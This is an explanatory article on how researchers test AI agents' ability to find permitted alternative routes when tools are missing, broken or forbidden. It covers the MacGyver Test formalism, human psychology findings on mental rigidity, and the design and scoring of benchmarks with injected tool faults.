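# Resourcefulness and resilience in AI agents: testing whether systems can solve tasks under unexpected constraints

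## What resourcefulness and resilience mean in an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions and reading their results. Suppose a user asks one to convert a price of 80 US dollars into euros. Normally the agent would send the price to a currency conversion service and pass on the answer. If the service is down, the agent can still search the web for the exchange rate, find that a dollar buys 0.90 euros, and multiply to get 72 euros. But it may instead call the service ten more times, give up, or reply with an invented number that looks about right.

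Tests of agents usually keep every tool in working order, so they give little information about how an agent responds when one fails. Some researchers therefore remove, break or forbid something the agent would normally rely on, and record whether it reaches the goal another way. Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, proposed an early framework for measuring resourcefulness and resilience this way. They had in mind space-exploration robots, search-and-rescue agents and household helpers, which will all meet situations their designers did not foresee.

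In the currency task, the conversion service is a tool, meaning anything the agent can use to act or get information. In software, a tool is usually a function. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) defines it as a callable function with a description of its inputs and outputs, which returns either a value or a failure message. For a robot, a tool can be a physical object such as a screwdriver. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory and runs its actions. When the model writes a request to convert 80 dollars, the harness sends the request and returns the reply to the model. A harness can therefore hide a fault, for instance by repeating a failed call until it succeeds.

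A baseline run is an attempt at the task with all tools working. A constrained run is an attempt at the same task under a constraint, which is any limit on the usual way of doing the task, such as the service being down. A backup route is a sequence of actions that still reaches the goal when the usual one does not, such as looking up the rate and multiplying. The baseline run matters because an agent that cannot convert prices with the service working will also fail when it is down, for reasons unrelated to the outage.

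### Resourcefulness, resilience and robustness

Resourcefulness is finding another permitted way to reach a goal with what is available. Resilience is keeping or regaining performance after something goes wrong. Robustness is performance that barely changes under disturbance. An agent that handles an outage well may show all three, but an agent can easily have one without the others.

Suppose an agent gets an error message from a service, waits a minute and calls the service again. The service is back, and the agent finishes the job. The agent was resilient because it regained its performance, but it didn't find a new way to do the task. Waiting would have been useless if the service had stayed down all day.

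An agent might have to convert forty prices while the conversion service is down. For each price, it calls the service, reads the error, looks up the exchange rate and multiplies. The agent is resourceful because it finds another way to convert the prices. But its resilience is poor, because it doesn't apply what it learned from one price to the next and reaches its step limit with half the list undone.

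An agent can be robust to a fault without showing resourcefulness. If the harness switches to a second conversion service whenever the main one fails, the agent's score will hardly change during an outage, even though the model never had a problem to solve. An agent that always looks up the rate and multiplies, and never uses the service, is also unaffected by the outage. Final answers alone don't distinguish these agents, so a tester has to read the log of what each one did.

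### Five kinds of constraint

Constraints differ in what they do to the tool and in what the agent can observe. The currency task has a version of each.

| Constraint | In the currency task | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is absent | The harness offers no conversion service | A list of tools without one |
| The tool fails openly | The service is down | An error message |
| The tool fails silently | The service divides by the rate where it should multiply | A normal-looking reply of 88.89 euros |
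| The tool is scarce or costly | The budget covers three calls, and there are forty prices | A working tool and a limit |
| A rule forbids the tool | The user wants the conversion done without the service | An instruction |

When a tool is absent, the agent can plan around it from the start. An open, or explicit, failure interrupts the agent's plan, but the error message identifies the problem. A silent failure (some papers say "implicit") produces no error message. The agent in the table has a backup route, but it has no reason to use it until it recognizes that 88.89 may be wrong. It could notice that when a dollar buys less than one euro, the price in euros must be below 80. A test with a silent failure therefore measures whether the agent checks its results, as well as its resourcefulness, and an agent can fail it without ever looking for an alternative.

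Scarcity differs from the other constraints because nothing is broken, so it tests planning rather than recovery. If an agent has to convert forty prices with only three calls to a currency converter, it can use one call to learn the rate and do the other thirty-nine conversions by multiplication. An agent that uses its three calls on the first three prices has failed to plan.

A forbidden tool differs from the other constraints because it is a prohibition, which the agent must respect, and not an obstacle such as an outage, which the agent may work around. The two can look alike during a run. The agent receives a refusal whether the service is unavailable or the agent lacks permission to use it, and in both cases it might get through with another person's login. Using that login would be doubtful even after an outage, and it is a violation, however ingenious, after an administrator has withdrawn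 the agent's access. The definition of resourcefulness therefore includes the word "permitted".

An agent can sometimes find an unusual way to complete a task without breaking a prohibition. In an example from Sarathy and Scheutz, an agent that must move a block without touching it can cover the block with a towel and push. Ye's test includes tools with lasting side effects. For example, one tool drafts an email and another sends it, and the checking software blocks the sending tool unless the user has explicitly asked for the email to be sent. If no permitted route is left, the agent should stop and report the problem, but a simple count of completed tasks would score this as a failure.

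### Three findings about people

An agent with web access and a calculator has the tools it needs to work around the outage, but it may still fail. Psychologists have known for most of a century that people also fail at problems they have the means to solve, and designers of AI tests have borrowed three of their findings.

Functional fixedness is the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. Karl Duncker, a German psychologist, described it in the 1930s with the candle problem. He gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and told them to attach the candle to a wall so that no wax would drip on the table. Many tried to tack the candle to the wall or glue it there with melted wax. Few thought to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. In 1952, Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with two groups who had the same objects and goal, but he gave one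 group the box full of tacks and the other the box empty. People who received the empty box were about twice as likely to solve the problem.

Wording alone can have an effect of similar size. When Michael Frank and Michael Ramscar gave Stanford undergraduates a written version of the candle problem in 2003, 23% solved it. With phrases such as "box of matches" underlined, 55% did. A change in phrasing may therefore move a language model's score on such text puzzles as much as a change in ability. When the tacks were in the box in a 1962 experiment by Sam Glucksberg, people who could win up to $20 for a fast solution did worse than people offered no prize.

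Using an object for one purpose can also make people less likely to use it for another soon afterward. Herbert Birch and Herbert Rabinowitz (1951) asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it, and the only heavy objects were an electrical switch and a relay. People who had just wired a circuit with the relay all chose the switch as the weight, and most people who had used the switch in their circuit chose the relay. People who hadn't wired a circuit were about equally likely to choose either object.

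The Einstellung effect is the tendency to keep using a method that has worked before when a better one is available. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water jars. In a typical practice problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour out enough to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After five problems with this solution, people got jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The old method works here, but so does adding A and C. Most of the practised group used the long method, while virtually everyone in a control group that had skipped the practice used the short one.

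Luchins also included a problem that the old method fails to solve, which is the closest match to a broken tool. *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mindfulness and mental rigidity, gives an example with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6. The practised method gives 9, and the right answer is to subtract 8 from 14. In one of Luchins's school experiments, 58% of the children failed this kind of problem under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters timed the children and told them that the result would affect their grades, only 3 of 98 solved it, although they could presumably subtract one number from another. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarises records of people thinking aloud, which show that they keep starting with the wrong jar even while they search for an alternative.

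The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg devised in 1948, adds a change in the rules. In the standard procedure, as described in *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment* (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009), a person matches cards to four key cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only whether each match is right or wrong, without revealing the rule. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. Matches that still follow the old rule are called perseverative errors and are counted separately from other mistakes. In 1963 Brenda Milner found that patients whose epilepsy arose in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, made more perseverative errors than patients whose epilepsy arose in other areas, but no more errors of other kinds.

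For decades clinicians took a low score on the card sorting test as a sign of frontal brain damage, but that use has not held up well. Nyhus and Barceló collect studies in which damage to the temporal lobe, the hippocampus or even the cerebellum lowers the score in much the same way. In 1991, Anderson and colleagues used the test to distinguish patients with frontal damage from other patients, and it classified only 62% correctly. A person can do badly because of trouble with attention, memory, using feedback or switching rules, and the score does not show which. Ye has adapted the test to language-model agents, and nothing suggests that their scores are easier to interpret.

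Studies also disagree on whether a long run of success makes a habit harder to drop. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil found that more practice problems made later performance worse. Manoussaki (2002) found the opposite in *Cognitive mechanisms underlying perseveration on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*. Twenty healthy participants made the fewest perseverative errors when the rule changed after fifteen correct matches, rather than five or ten. In a further study, 26 people each took only one version, and those given fifteen again made fewer of these errors than those given five. Manoussaki suggests that a short run leaves people unsure what the rule was, so they cannot make good use of being told "wrong".

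The samples are small and the tasks rather different, but one difference between the tasks may matter for agents. The card sorter is told that the old rule has failed, whereas on many of the jar problems the old method still gives correct answers, so nothing prompts a change. Long success with a tool might likewise help an agent spot an open failure but make it slower to suspect a silent one. This is a guess, but it is a reason to test the two kinds of failure separately.

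### A missing ability or a harder task

Suppose an agent gets 95 of 100 currency conversions right with the service and 60 of 100 without it. The agent doesn't necessarily lack resourcefulness, because the backup route has more steps than the usual one and the agent can make a mistake at any of them. For example, it might find the right route every time and then misread the exchange rate.

Luchins's control group suggests a way to separate these explanations. Its members faced the same jar problems without the practice, and their success showed that the short solution was easy enough. The equivalent test for an agent is to tell it to look up the rate and multiply, so that it has no outage to discover. If the agent then gets about 60 right, the drop from 95 comes from the difficulty of that method. If it gets 93 right, it could use the method all along, and its failures during the outage came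 mostly from not finding or not choosing it. Even then, the card sorting test shows why the exact cause may still be unclear. The agent may have missed the fault, noticed it but not looked for an alternative, or looked for one and then gone back to the failed service.

Human evidence gives some reason to think flexibility is partly separate from general ability. Luchins and Luchins found no significant relation between children's IQ and the Einstellung effect, but they tested only one task, and the result may not apply to language models.

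When an AI agent fails under an unexpected constraint, it may lack an ability, or the constraint may only have made the task harder. If the task only got harder, agents should improve on constrained tasks as they improve on everything else, and a separate test would add little to ordinary ones. But an agent that lacks an ability could score near the top on ordinary tests and still fail when a service goes down.

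## The MacGyver Test and its formal definition of a resourcefulness problem

Sarathy and Scheutz proposed the MacGyver Test as an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The MacGyver Test gives an agent a problem it can't solve with what it knows at the start, so it has to discover something new. This is harder than handling an outage of the currency service, where the agent already knows how to search the web and multiply. The test is named after a 1980s television series about a secret agent who escapes from danger using common objects such as paper clips and rubber bands.

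### Problems outside what the agent knows

The definition uses classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program finds a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A state is a set of facts, such as "the screw is loose". An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A transition function gives the state that results from taking an action in the current state. The states S, the actions A and the transition function γ form a planning domain, Σ = (S, A, γ). A planning problem adds a starting state and a goal, and a plan solves the problem if its actions lead from the starting state to one where the goal is true.

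Sarathy and Scheutz define three nested domains. The universe contains every state, action and transition available to any agent. A world is the part of the universe open to one kind of agent, given its sensors and moving parts. A subdomain is the part of that world that a particular agent knows about at a given moment. For example, turning a screw with a coin is in a robot's world if its gripper can do it, but outside its subdomain if the robot doesn't know about that action.

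A MacGyver problem is a planning problem whose goal the agent can reach in its world but not in its subdomain. If the goal is reachable in the subdomain, the agent only has to plan. If it is unreachable even in the world, that kind of agent cannot do the task at all.

The printed formula is stricter than this description. It requires the goal to be true in every state that is reachable in the world but not in the subdomain. A robot that can pick up a coin in the world can reach a new state in which it holds the coin but the screw is still loose. The goal is false in that state, so the missing-screwdriver problem would not qualify under the formula. To match the description, the formula would have to require that the goal is true in at least one state reachable in the world and in no state reachable in the subdomain.

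### The missing screwdriver

In the main example, a robot has to tighten a screw that sits loosely in two blocks. Its toolbox should hold a screwdriver, pliers and a hammer, and a towel, a coin, a mug and some duct tape are lying nearby. The robot knows these actions, along with one for placing a fastener in the blocks:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Select | The tool is available and is the proper tool for the fastener | The robot holds the tool |
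| Reach and engage | The robot holds the tool, which is the proper one and can reach the fastener | The tool is coupled to the fastener |
| Grab | The robot holds a tool that can grip | The tool is coupled to the fastener |
| Install | The tool is coupled to the fastener, which is in the blocks | The fastener is secure |

If the robot has a screwdriver, it selects the screwdriver, engages the screw and installs the screw. Without a screwdriver, it still needs a tool coupled to the screw. "Reach and engage" works only with the proper tool, which is missing. "Grab" would work with the pliers, but the robot has to be holding them first. It can pick up a tool only with "select", which works only on the proper tool for a fastener. Pliers are not the proper tool for any fastener, so the robot cannot reach the goal.

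Sarathy and Scheutz do not spell out this last step, and they left out part of the domain for lack of space. But the step shows that whether the robot has a MacGyver problem can depend on how someone wrote the actions. If the list had named pliers as a proper tool for nails, the same robot with the same objects would have had no MacGyver problem, because it could have selected the pliers for a nail, grabbed the screw instead and installed it.

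The proposed solution is to relax the actions so that they apply to any object, not only to tools. If the robot also drops the requirement for a proper tool, it can try to engage the screw with the coin. The relaxed action also accepts the towel and the mug, so the robot has to work out or test which objects fit. If the screw is deeply recessed, the coin fits the slot but can't reach it. The robot can then grip the coin with the pliers and use the two as one long tool, perhaps with duct tape for support. This also requires changing "grab" to accept a coin, where it previously accepted only a fastener.

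A domain extension adds to the subdomain a state, action or transition that exists in the world, such as engaging a screw with a coin. An insightful strategy combines a plan with at least one change to the domain, after which the agent can reach the goal by ordinary planning. Here the robot tries the coin, learns that it turns the screw and adds the new action. It can then solve the problem with a routine three-step plan.

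An agent can extend its domain through observation, introspection or advice. A robot told to use the coin therefore also carries out an insightful strategy, although it has discovered nothing itself. A tester who wants to measure resourcefulness has to withhold such hints, although the definition does not require this.

### Recognising a MacGyver problem

Sarathy and Scheutz prove two theorems about recognising these problems. The first is that the task is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine in finite time whether a problem is of this kind. The agent's world has a finite number of states, so the program can search both the world and the subdomain and check where the goal is reachable.

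The second theorem is that the question is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. The growth comes from the number of possible facts. With ten objects and a relation that links three of them at a time, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible facts, each true or false, and so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Linking one more object in the relation multiplies the number of facts by ten.

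The result builds on earlier work on ordinary planning. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, showed that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete when there are finitely many named objects and the actions are given as part of the problem. If the language also has function symbols, which can build endless new terms from old ones, no program can decide the question in every case. If the facts contain no variables, the problem is in PSPACE, meaning the memory needed grows only polynomially with the problem's size. These are worst-case results, and a person can still solve the screwdriver example by hand.

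The proof of the second theorem contains an error. To show that recognising MacGyver problems is at least as hard as planning, Sarathy and Scheutz take any planning problem and make it the agent's subdomain. They build a larger world by adding a new goal state and a transition to it from every other state. They claim that the original problem has a solution if and only if the new one is a MacGyver problem. But the added transitions always make the goal reachable in the larger world, so the new problem is a MacGyver problem exactly when the original has no solution.

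The theorem is still true despite the error. The corrected argument shows that recognising MacGyver problems is at least as hard as recognising planning problems without a solution. Recognising unsolvable planning problems is also EXPSPACE-complete, because a program that decides whether a plan exists can reverse its answer using the same memory. In a more direct proof, the planning problem remains the world and the agent has a subdomain with no actions. Unless the goal is already true at the start, the agent then has a MacGyver problem exactly when the planning problem has a solution.

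Both theorems assume a full description of the agent's world, but the agent has only its subdomain. If it searches everything it knows and finds no plan, it still can't tell whether an undiscovered action would help or the task is impossible. A test designer, by contrast, can check that the known actions fail and then carry out one solution that works.

### Measuring difficulty and progress

The MacGyver Test also has a measure of difficulty, the M-number. It is the Kolmogorov complexity of the insightful strategies in a problem's best solutions, or the length of the shortest computer program that lists them. A million zeros have low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. A strategy that joins a coin to a pair of pliers would presumably need a longer program than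 one that uses the coin alone.

No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Sarathy and Scheutz suggest using a computable approximation, but they acknowledge that identifying the best solutions would still require an oracle. Another weakness is that the M-number measures the whole set of best strategies. If a coin, a key and a belt buckle all work equally well, the program has to list all three, so the M-number may rise even though the agent has three chances of finding an answer.

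The paper's measure of an agent's progress is also hard to apply. An imagined judge considers every computable hypothesis about how the agent behaves, scores the agent's performance under each, and adds up the scores, giving simpler hypotheses more weight. "The MacGyver Test" leaves the performance score undefined but suggests that it should be proportional to the agent's resourcefulness, which the test was meant to measure.

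*MacGyver Problems* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2018) revises the account and lists informal measures in place of the M-number. Some describe the problem, such as the number of dead-end states from which the agent can never succeed. Others describe the solution, such as the number of domain changes it took, or the agent's abilities, since a robot without an arm can't be expected to pick up a block. The revised account also allows credit for partial progress, so an agent that partly solves a very hard problem might score higher than one that fully solves an easy one.

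### How an agent could find the missing action

The 2017 definition describes an agent before and after a discovery but gives little detail on how the agent makes it. In *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022) criticise it for leaving out learning-based methods and for not describing how an agent might change its domain. In their own definition, an agent's known states and actions form a conceptual space that is too small for the task, and the agent applies some function to that space to discover new concepts. In their example, a robot must leave a room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses a switch. The robot knows how to push a box onto an empty spot and has to discover that it can also push the box onto the switch.

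The definition covers learning as well as planning, but it does not specify the function. The discovery closely resembles the one with the coin, because in both cases the robot drops a restriction on an action it already has. The 2018 account of MacGyver problems uses the same idea in Cup World, where the robot has a cup instead of a towel for moving the block it may not touch. The robot breaks its pick-and-place routine into smaller actions and drops the requirement to lift an object before moving it, which lets it nudge objects along the table. It later sets a cup over the block, notices that the block has disappeared from view, and learns that sliding the cup also moves the block. This is a sketch of a possible solution, and Sarathy and Scheutz say that nobody had yet achieved a general one.

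Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, had already worked out when an agent that doesn't know all its actions can learn to act almost as well as possible. They adapt the Markov decision process, a model in which an agent takes actions that change the state with certain probabilities and bring rewards. In their version, the agent knows that it may be missing some actions and can explore to find them. Let D(t) be the probability that the t-th attempt finds the one remaining action, given that all earlier attempts failed. If every D(t) is below 1, the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible when the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … grows without limit. Otherwise, no method can guarantee it.

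Suppose the chance of success is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third, so that D(t) = 1/(t + 1)². The chance of finding nothing in t attempts is then (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), which is 75% after one attempt, about 55% after ten, and never as low as 50%. If the chances are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit, and the chance of finding nothing in 99 attempts is 1%. A persistent agent is therefore sure to succeed eventually only if its chance of discovery doesn't fall too fast. A robot that tries the objects on a bench one by one does better still, because each failure leaves fewer candidates.

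*SPOTTER*, a later paper by Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020), describes a system that makes such discoveries in a simple setting. It extends the MacGyver problem to the "stretch task", which can be solved, but not by any plan built from the agent's current list of actions. In one puzzle, a ball blocks a locked door and the planner has no action for moving it, although the agent can make basic movements such as turning and picking things up. When planning fails, the agent explores by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, until it reaches a state from which it can plan the rest. It then learns a reliable way to reach such states and adds it to the planner as a new action, which it can reuse for other goals.

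On three puzzles with doors and movable objects, SPOTTER beat systems that used only reinforcement learning. The puzzles were small grid worlds where every action has a fixed result, and the missing action was a combination of movements the agent could already make. A robot that has to learn what a coin can be used for has to search through more possibilities. *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction* (2020) also draws on the MacGyver definition, for robots that build tools from the objects available.

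### What lies outside a language model's knowledge

Anyone can check whether turning a screw with a coin is on a planning robot's written list of actions, but a language model has no such list. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) measures how new something is to a trained system by comparing it with the training data. By this standard, the screwdriver problem is probably not new to a large language model, since people have often written about using a coin. If the model suggests a coin, it may be recalling advice rather than discovering the solution. The same doubt applies to the more than 1,600 written problems collected in *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) to test language models.

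The subdomain could instead mean whatever the model thinks of during a particular run, but then it no longer has a clear boundary. Suppose a model suggests the coin in 30% of runs. The chance that it does so at least once in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The goal is out of reach in most single runs but very likely within reach over ten, so whether this is a MacGyver problem depends on how many attempts the tester allows. The wording of the task could also matter, as it did for students given the candle problem.

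Formal theories of novelty define unexpected situations in other ways. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, summarises several of them. SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, treats a situation as novel if it violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world. The AI researcher Pat Langley describes novelty as a transformation of the environment. The definition in *RAPid-Learn* (2022) is closer to the MacGyver problem. The agent meets objects, relations, states or actions that share nothing with those it knows, and its plan fails during execution.

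*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring both how different a situation is from everything the agent has experienced and how much worse the agent does than the best possible action would have done. The second measurement is important because a change may have no effect on the task. Its experiments used agents that balance a pole on a moving cart by simulating the result of each push. The agents usually balanced the pole just as well when their simulations assumed the wrong gravity or pole length, so a tester who had changed only gravity would have learned little about adaptation.

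They also argue that any theory which generates novelties from a fixed list of worlds and transformations must be incomplete, since the list defines a closed world. The objection applies to the MacGyver Test because its designer has to describe the agent's world in advance. If the robot turns the screw with the edge of the toolbox lid, and nobody listed the lid as an object, the formal problem does not include that solution, although a human judge could still give the robot credit.

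A more practical approach for language models is to examine what a successful run depended on rather than what the model knows. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, do this for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They start with a run that solved the task and look for an assumption it relied on that the instructions never stated, such as being able to write files to a certain folder. They then break that assumption, in this case by making the folder read-only, while keeping the instructions and the test of success the same. The agent doesn't know about the change. The task must remain solvable, and their software keeps a changed task only if the original reference solution now fails and an adapted one succeeds.

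The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the changed ones. Singh and colleagues also run a version that tells the agent what has changed, but not what to do about it. If an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed ones and 80% when told of the change, its adaptation gap is 30 points, and telling it recovers 20 of them. Those 20 points reflect trouble working out what had changed, and the other 10 reflect trouble coping with a known change. In their experiments, telling the agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the gap.

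All seven models did worse on the changed tasks, and the best models on the original tasks were not always the best at adapting. On one set of 140 task pairs, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and 61.9% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.4% and 74.2%. This is some evidence that adaptation is partly separate from ordinary competence. But the assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs, and a changed task stayed in the set only if GPT-5.5 could solve it at least once. The selection favours GPT-5.5 and may also affect comparisons between the other models, since making a folder read-only doesn't hinder a model that would never have used it.

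## How to build and score a test with a missing tool

Singh and colleagues choose what to break by examining a successful run. A designer can also write the task around a planned fault, which gives more control over what the agent can do afterward. The steps are to choose a task with at least two routes to a solution, check that one of them still works after the fault, decide which tool fails and when, give every model the same fault, and check the result.

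### Building the task

The task needs a second route that works without the tool that will fail, as the currency task has. Writing such tasks by hand is slow, so *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) generated them from database queries. For example, a query for the salaries of everyone who reports to Shelley contains a smaller query for Shelley's employee number. One function can run the whole query, or two functions can run the parts in turn, and both routes give the same answer.

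The designer then has to show that the backup route still works without the tool. A program can check this by starting with the facts the agent is given and adding the output of every tool whose inputs are already available. It repeats this step until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. In the currency task, it starts with the price in dollars. With the conversion service removed, it can still get the rate from a web search and the price in euros from the calculator. If the designer removes web search too, the program can't reach a price in euros, so the task is impossible. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses a program to list the routes through each task, and it blocks tools only in ways that leave at least one route open.

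This check covers only the tools on the designer's list. An agent could still answer without them by remembering a recent exchange rate from its training data, or by guessing. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by filling their database with values that an agent can't infer from common sense. The check may also miss practical problems, such as two tools that depend on the same server. The designer should therefore complete the task once with the fault in place, since a successful run without the fault doesn't prove that the task is still solvable.

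The next decision is which tool fails, when and for how long. If the tool works again after one failed call, the agent only has to retry, so a test with a missing tool has to keep that tool unavailable for the rest of the run. The software described in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) intercepts the first call to a chosen tool, then follows a preset rule for later calls.

The moment of failure also affects what the agent can safely do next. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that charges a customer for a subscription renewal. If the connection drops before the payment goes through, the agent can safely try again, but if the payment goes through and only the confirmation is lost, a second attempt charges the customer again. The agent may receive the same timeout message in both cases.

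The designer decides the faulty replies in advance, including their wording, so that every model gets the same fault. An error message in *Hell or High Water* includes a hint to try a different function, which many real services wouldn't give. The harness should also be the same for every model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes several harness features that help an agent recover, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance. If only one of two models runs with the plugin, the difference between their scores partly reflects the harness.

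Finally, the tester checks the result. If the task is to answer a question, a program can compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. If the task is to change something, the program has to inspect the files or records afterward. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) does this for agents working in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, and also checks that they did the required reading and verification. Its instructions give the agent the text to write, so poor writing doesn't count as a failure to recover.

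Some tasks need both checks. An agent that reports 88.89 euros instead of 72 has changed no records, so inspecting them would not reveal the error. Checking only the agent's report would miss a double charge if the agent truthfully says that the subscription is active. Sah and colleagues therefore also record every action that changed something outside the agent. When they tested two small language models on tasks where the confirmation of an action was lost, simply retrying caused a duplicate action in 53% of trials.

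### Why random faults make models hard to compare

A simpler method is to let each call fail with some probability. *Same Error, Different Recovery* notes that the Gaia2 benchmark works this way. The type of fault can also be random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 30% of faults are timeouts, 20% are refusals because the agent has made too many requests, and 2% are empty replies. Random faults can resemble real outages, but they make it hard to tell which model recovers better.

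One problem is that when calls fail at random, an agent that makes more of them, perhaps because it checks its work, gets a harder test. If each call has a 40% chance of failing, an agent that makes two calls meets at least one fault in 64% of runs (1 − 0.6²), while an agent that makes five calls meets at least one in 92% of runs (1 − 0.6⁵).

Luck can also affect an agent's score. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bench2Robust* that an agent that retries blindly looks robust when a fault happens to clear, while a sensible response can score badly when the fault persists. If each call has a 40% chance of failing, an agent that only repeats the same call succeeds within three attempts about 94% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore decide in advance whether the original route stays open, the agent has to switch tools, or no route remains. They also add random faults, but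 no more than five per run and two in a row for any one tool.

If the designer always disables the same tool, some agents may never call it. Suppose services A and B both convert currencies, and the test disables A. An agent that calls B first will finish without encountering the fault and look as if it had recovered. To avoid this, the harness can wait until the agent calls either service, then disable that one and leave the other working. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this rule in the ToolMaze benchmark in *When Tools Fail*. Wang and colleagues disable the first correct function an agent tries.

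The same rule can leave different models with different backup routes. In *Hell or High Water*, an agent that starts with the single function has to recover with two, while an agent that starts with the pair may be left with the single one. Llama 3.1 had the single-function backup in 545 of 830 questions, compared with 358 for GPT-4o. If one backup is harder than the other, part of the difference between the models' scores comes from their first choices. Reporting success separately for each backup would show how large that part is.

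### Measures and a worked example

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Finished runs ÷ all runs |
| Relative drop | (Baseline success rate − constrained success rate) ÷ baseline success rate |
| Recovery rate | Runs with a correct response to the fault ÷ runs that met the fault |
| Recovery cost of a run | 1 − (minimum steps needed ÷ steps taken), or 1 if the task fails |

The relative drop accounts for differences in the agents' initial success rates. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% and one that falls from 40% to 20% both lose 20 percentage points, but the first loses a quarter of its successes and the second loses half.

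Which response counts as correct for the recovery rate depends on the fault. The agent should retry after a temporary fault, switch to another method after a permanent one, and stop if no method remains. A run can count as a recovery even if the agent later fails for another reason, so the tester has to read the log as well as the final result.

Recovery cost counts steps from the first faulty reply. If the agent needs at least 4 steps to finish from there and takes 8, its recovery cost is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced this measure, treat a run that takes fewer steps than the supposed minimum as taking exactly the minimum, so recovery cost is never negative.

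In an invented example, an agent attempts 20 currency tasks ten times each with the conversion service working. It finishes 160 of the 200 runs, so its baseline success rate is 80%. It then makes another 200 runs in which the service fails on the first call and stays down.

The agent meets the fault in 180 of the constrained runs. In 90 of them it switches to looking up the rate, and it finishes 84 of these. It fails the other six, perhaps because it misreads the rate. The remaining 90 runs, in which it doesn't recover, all fail. In the 20 runs where it never meets the fault, the agent finishes 10 by looking up the rate from the start and fails 10 before reaching the conversion.

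The success rate is (84 + 10)/200 = 47%, the recovery rate is 90/180 = 50%, and the relative drop is (80 − 47)/80 = 41%. The success and recovery rates are close only by coincidence. If the agent had finished all 20 runs that never met the fault, its success rate would have been 52%, but the recovery rate would still have been 50%.

If the 84 successful recoveries each took twice the minimum number of steps, each has a cost of 0.5. The other 96 runs that met the fault each have a cost of 1, so the average cost is (84 × 0.5 + 96)/180 = 0.77. Zhu and colleagues divide by all runs, including those that never met the fault, which would give 0.69. This can make an agent look efficient because it rarely met the fault, so dividing by the 180 affected runs is safer.

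Sah and colleagues use another measure to separate recovery from ordinary competence. They pair each constrained run with a baseline run that has the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They then count only the pairs in which the baseline run succeeded:

Conditional success rate = pairs in which both runs succeed ÷ pairs in which the baseline run succeeds

If 88 of the 94 successful constrained runs in the example belong to such pairs, the conditional success rate is 88/160 = 55%. In *UndoBench*, agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 baseline runs and 1,124 of the matching runs with a fault. Every successful run with a fault was paired with a successful baseline run, so the conditional rate was 1,124/2,406, or 46.7%. Sah and colleagues call this a recovery rate, but it counts finished tasks, whereas the recovery rate in the table counts correct responses to the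 fault.

### Telling the agent in advance

In the worked example, success falls by 33 points when the service fails. To help explain the loss, the tester runs a third condition, removing the service from the list of tools and telling the agent at the start that it is absent. The agent still has to find and use the backup route, but it doesn't have to discover a failure or abandon a plan.

| Condition | Success rate | Change |
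|---|---|---|
| The service works | 80% | |
| The agent knows from the start that the service is absent | 62% | −18 points |
| The service fails during the run | 47% | −15 points |

The first 18 points come from the harder route, and the other 15 come from having to switch. Switching includes noticing the fault, giving up the original plan and finishing with fewer steps left.

The 18 points still combine finding the backup route with carrying it out. The test suggested earlier, which tells the agent to look up the rate and multiply, would separate the two. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time on that test, carrying out the route accounts for 10 points and finding it for 8. The extra instruction might also make the agent more careful in general. A tester can check for this by adding a similar message to the baseline about a missing tool that the task doesn't need.

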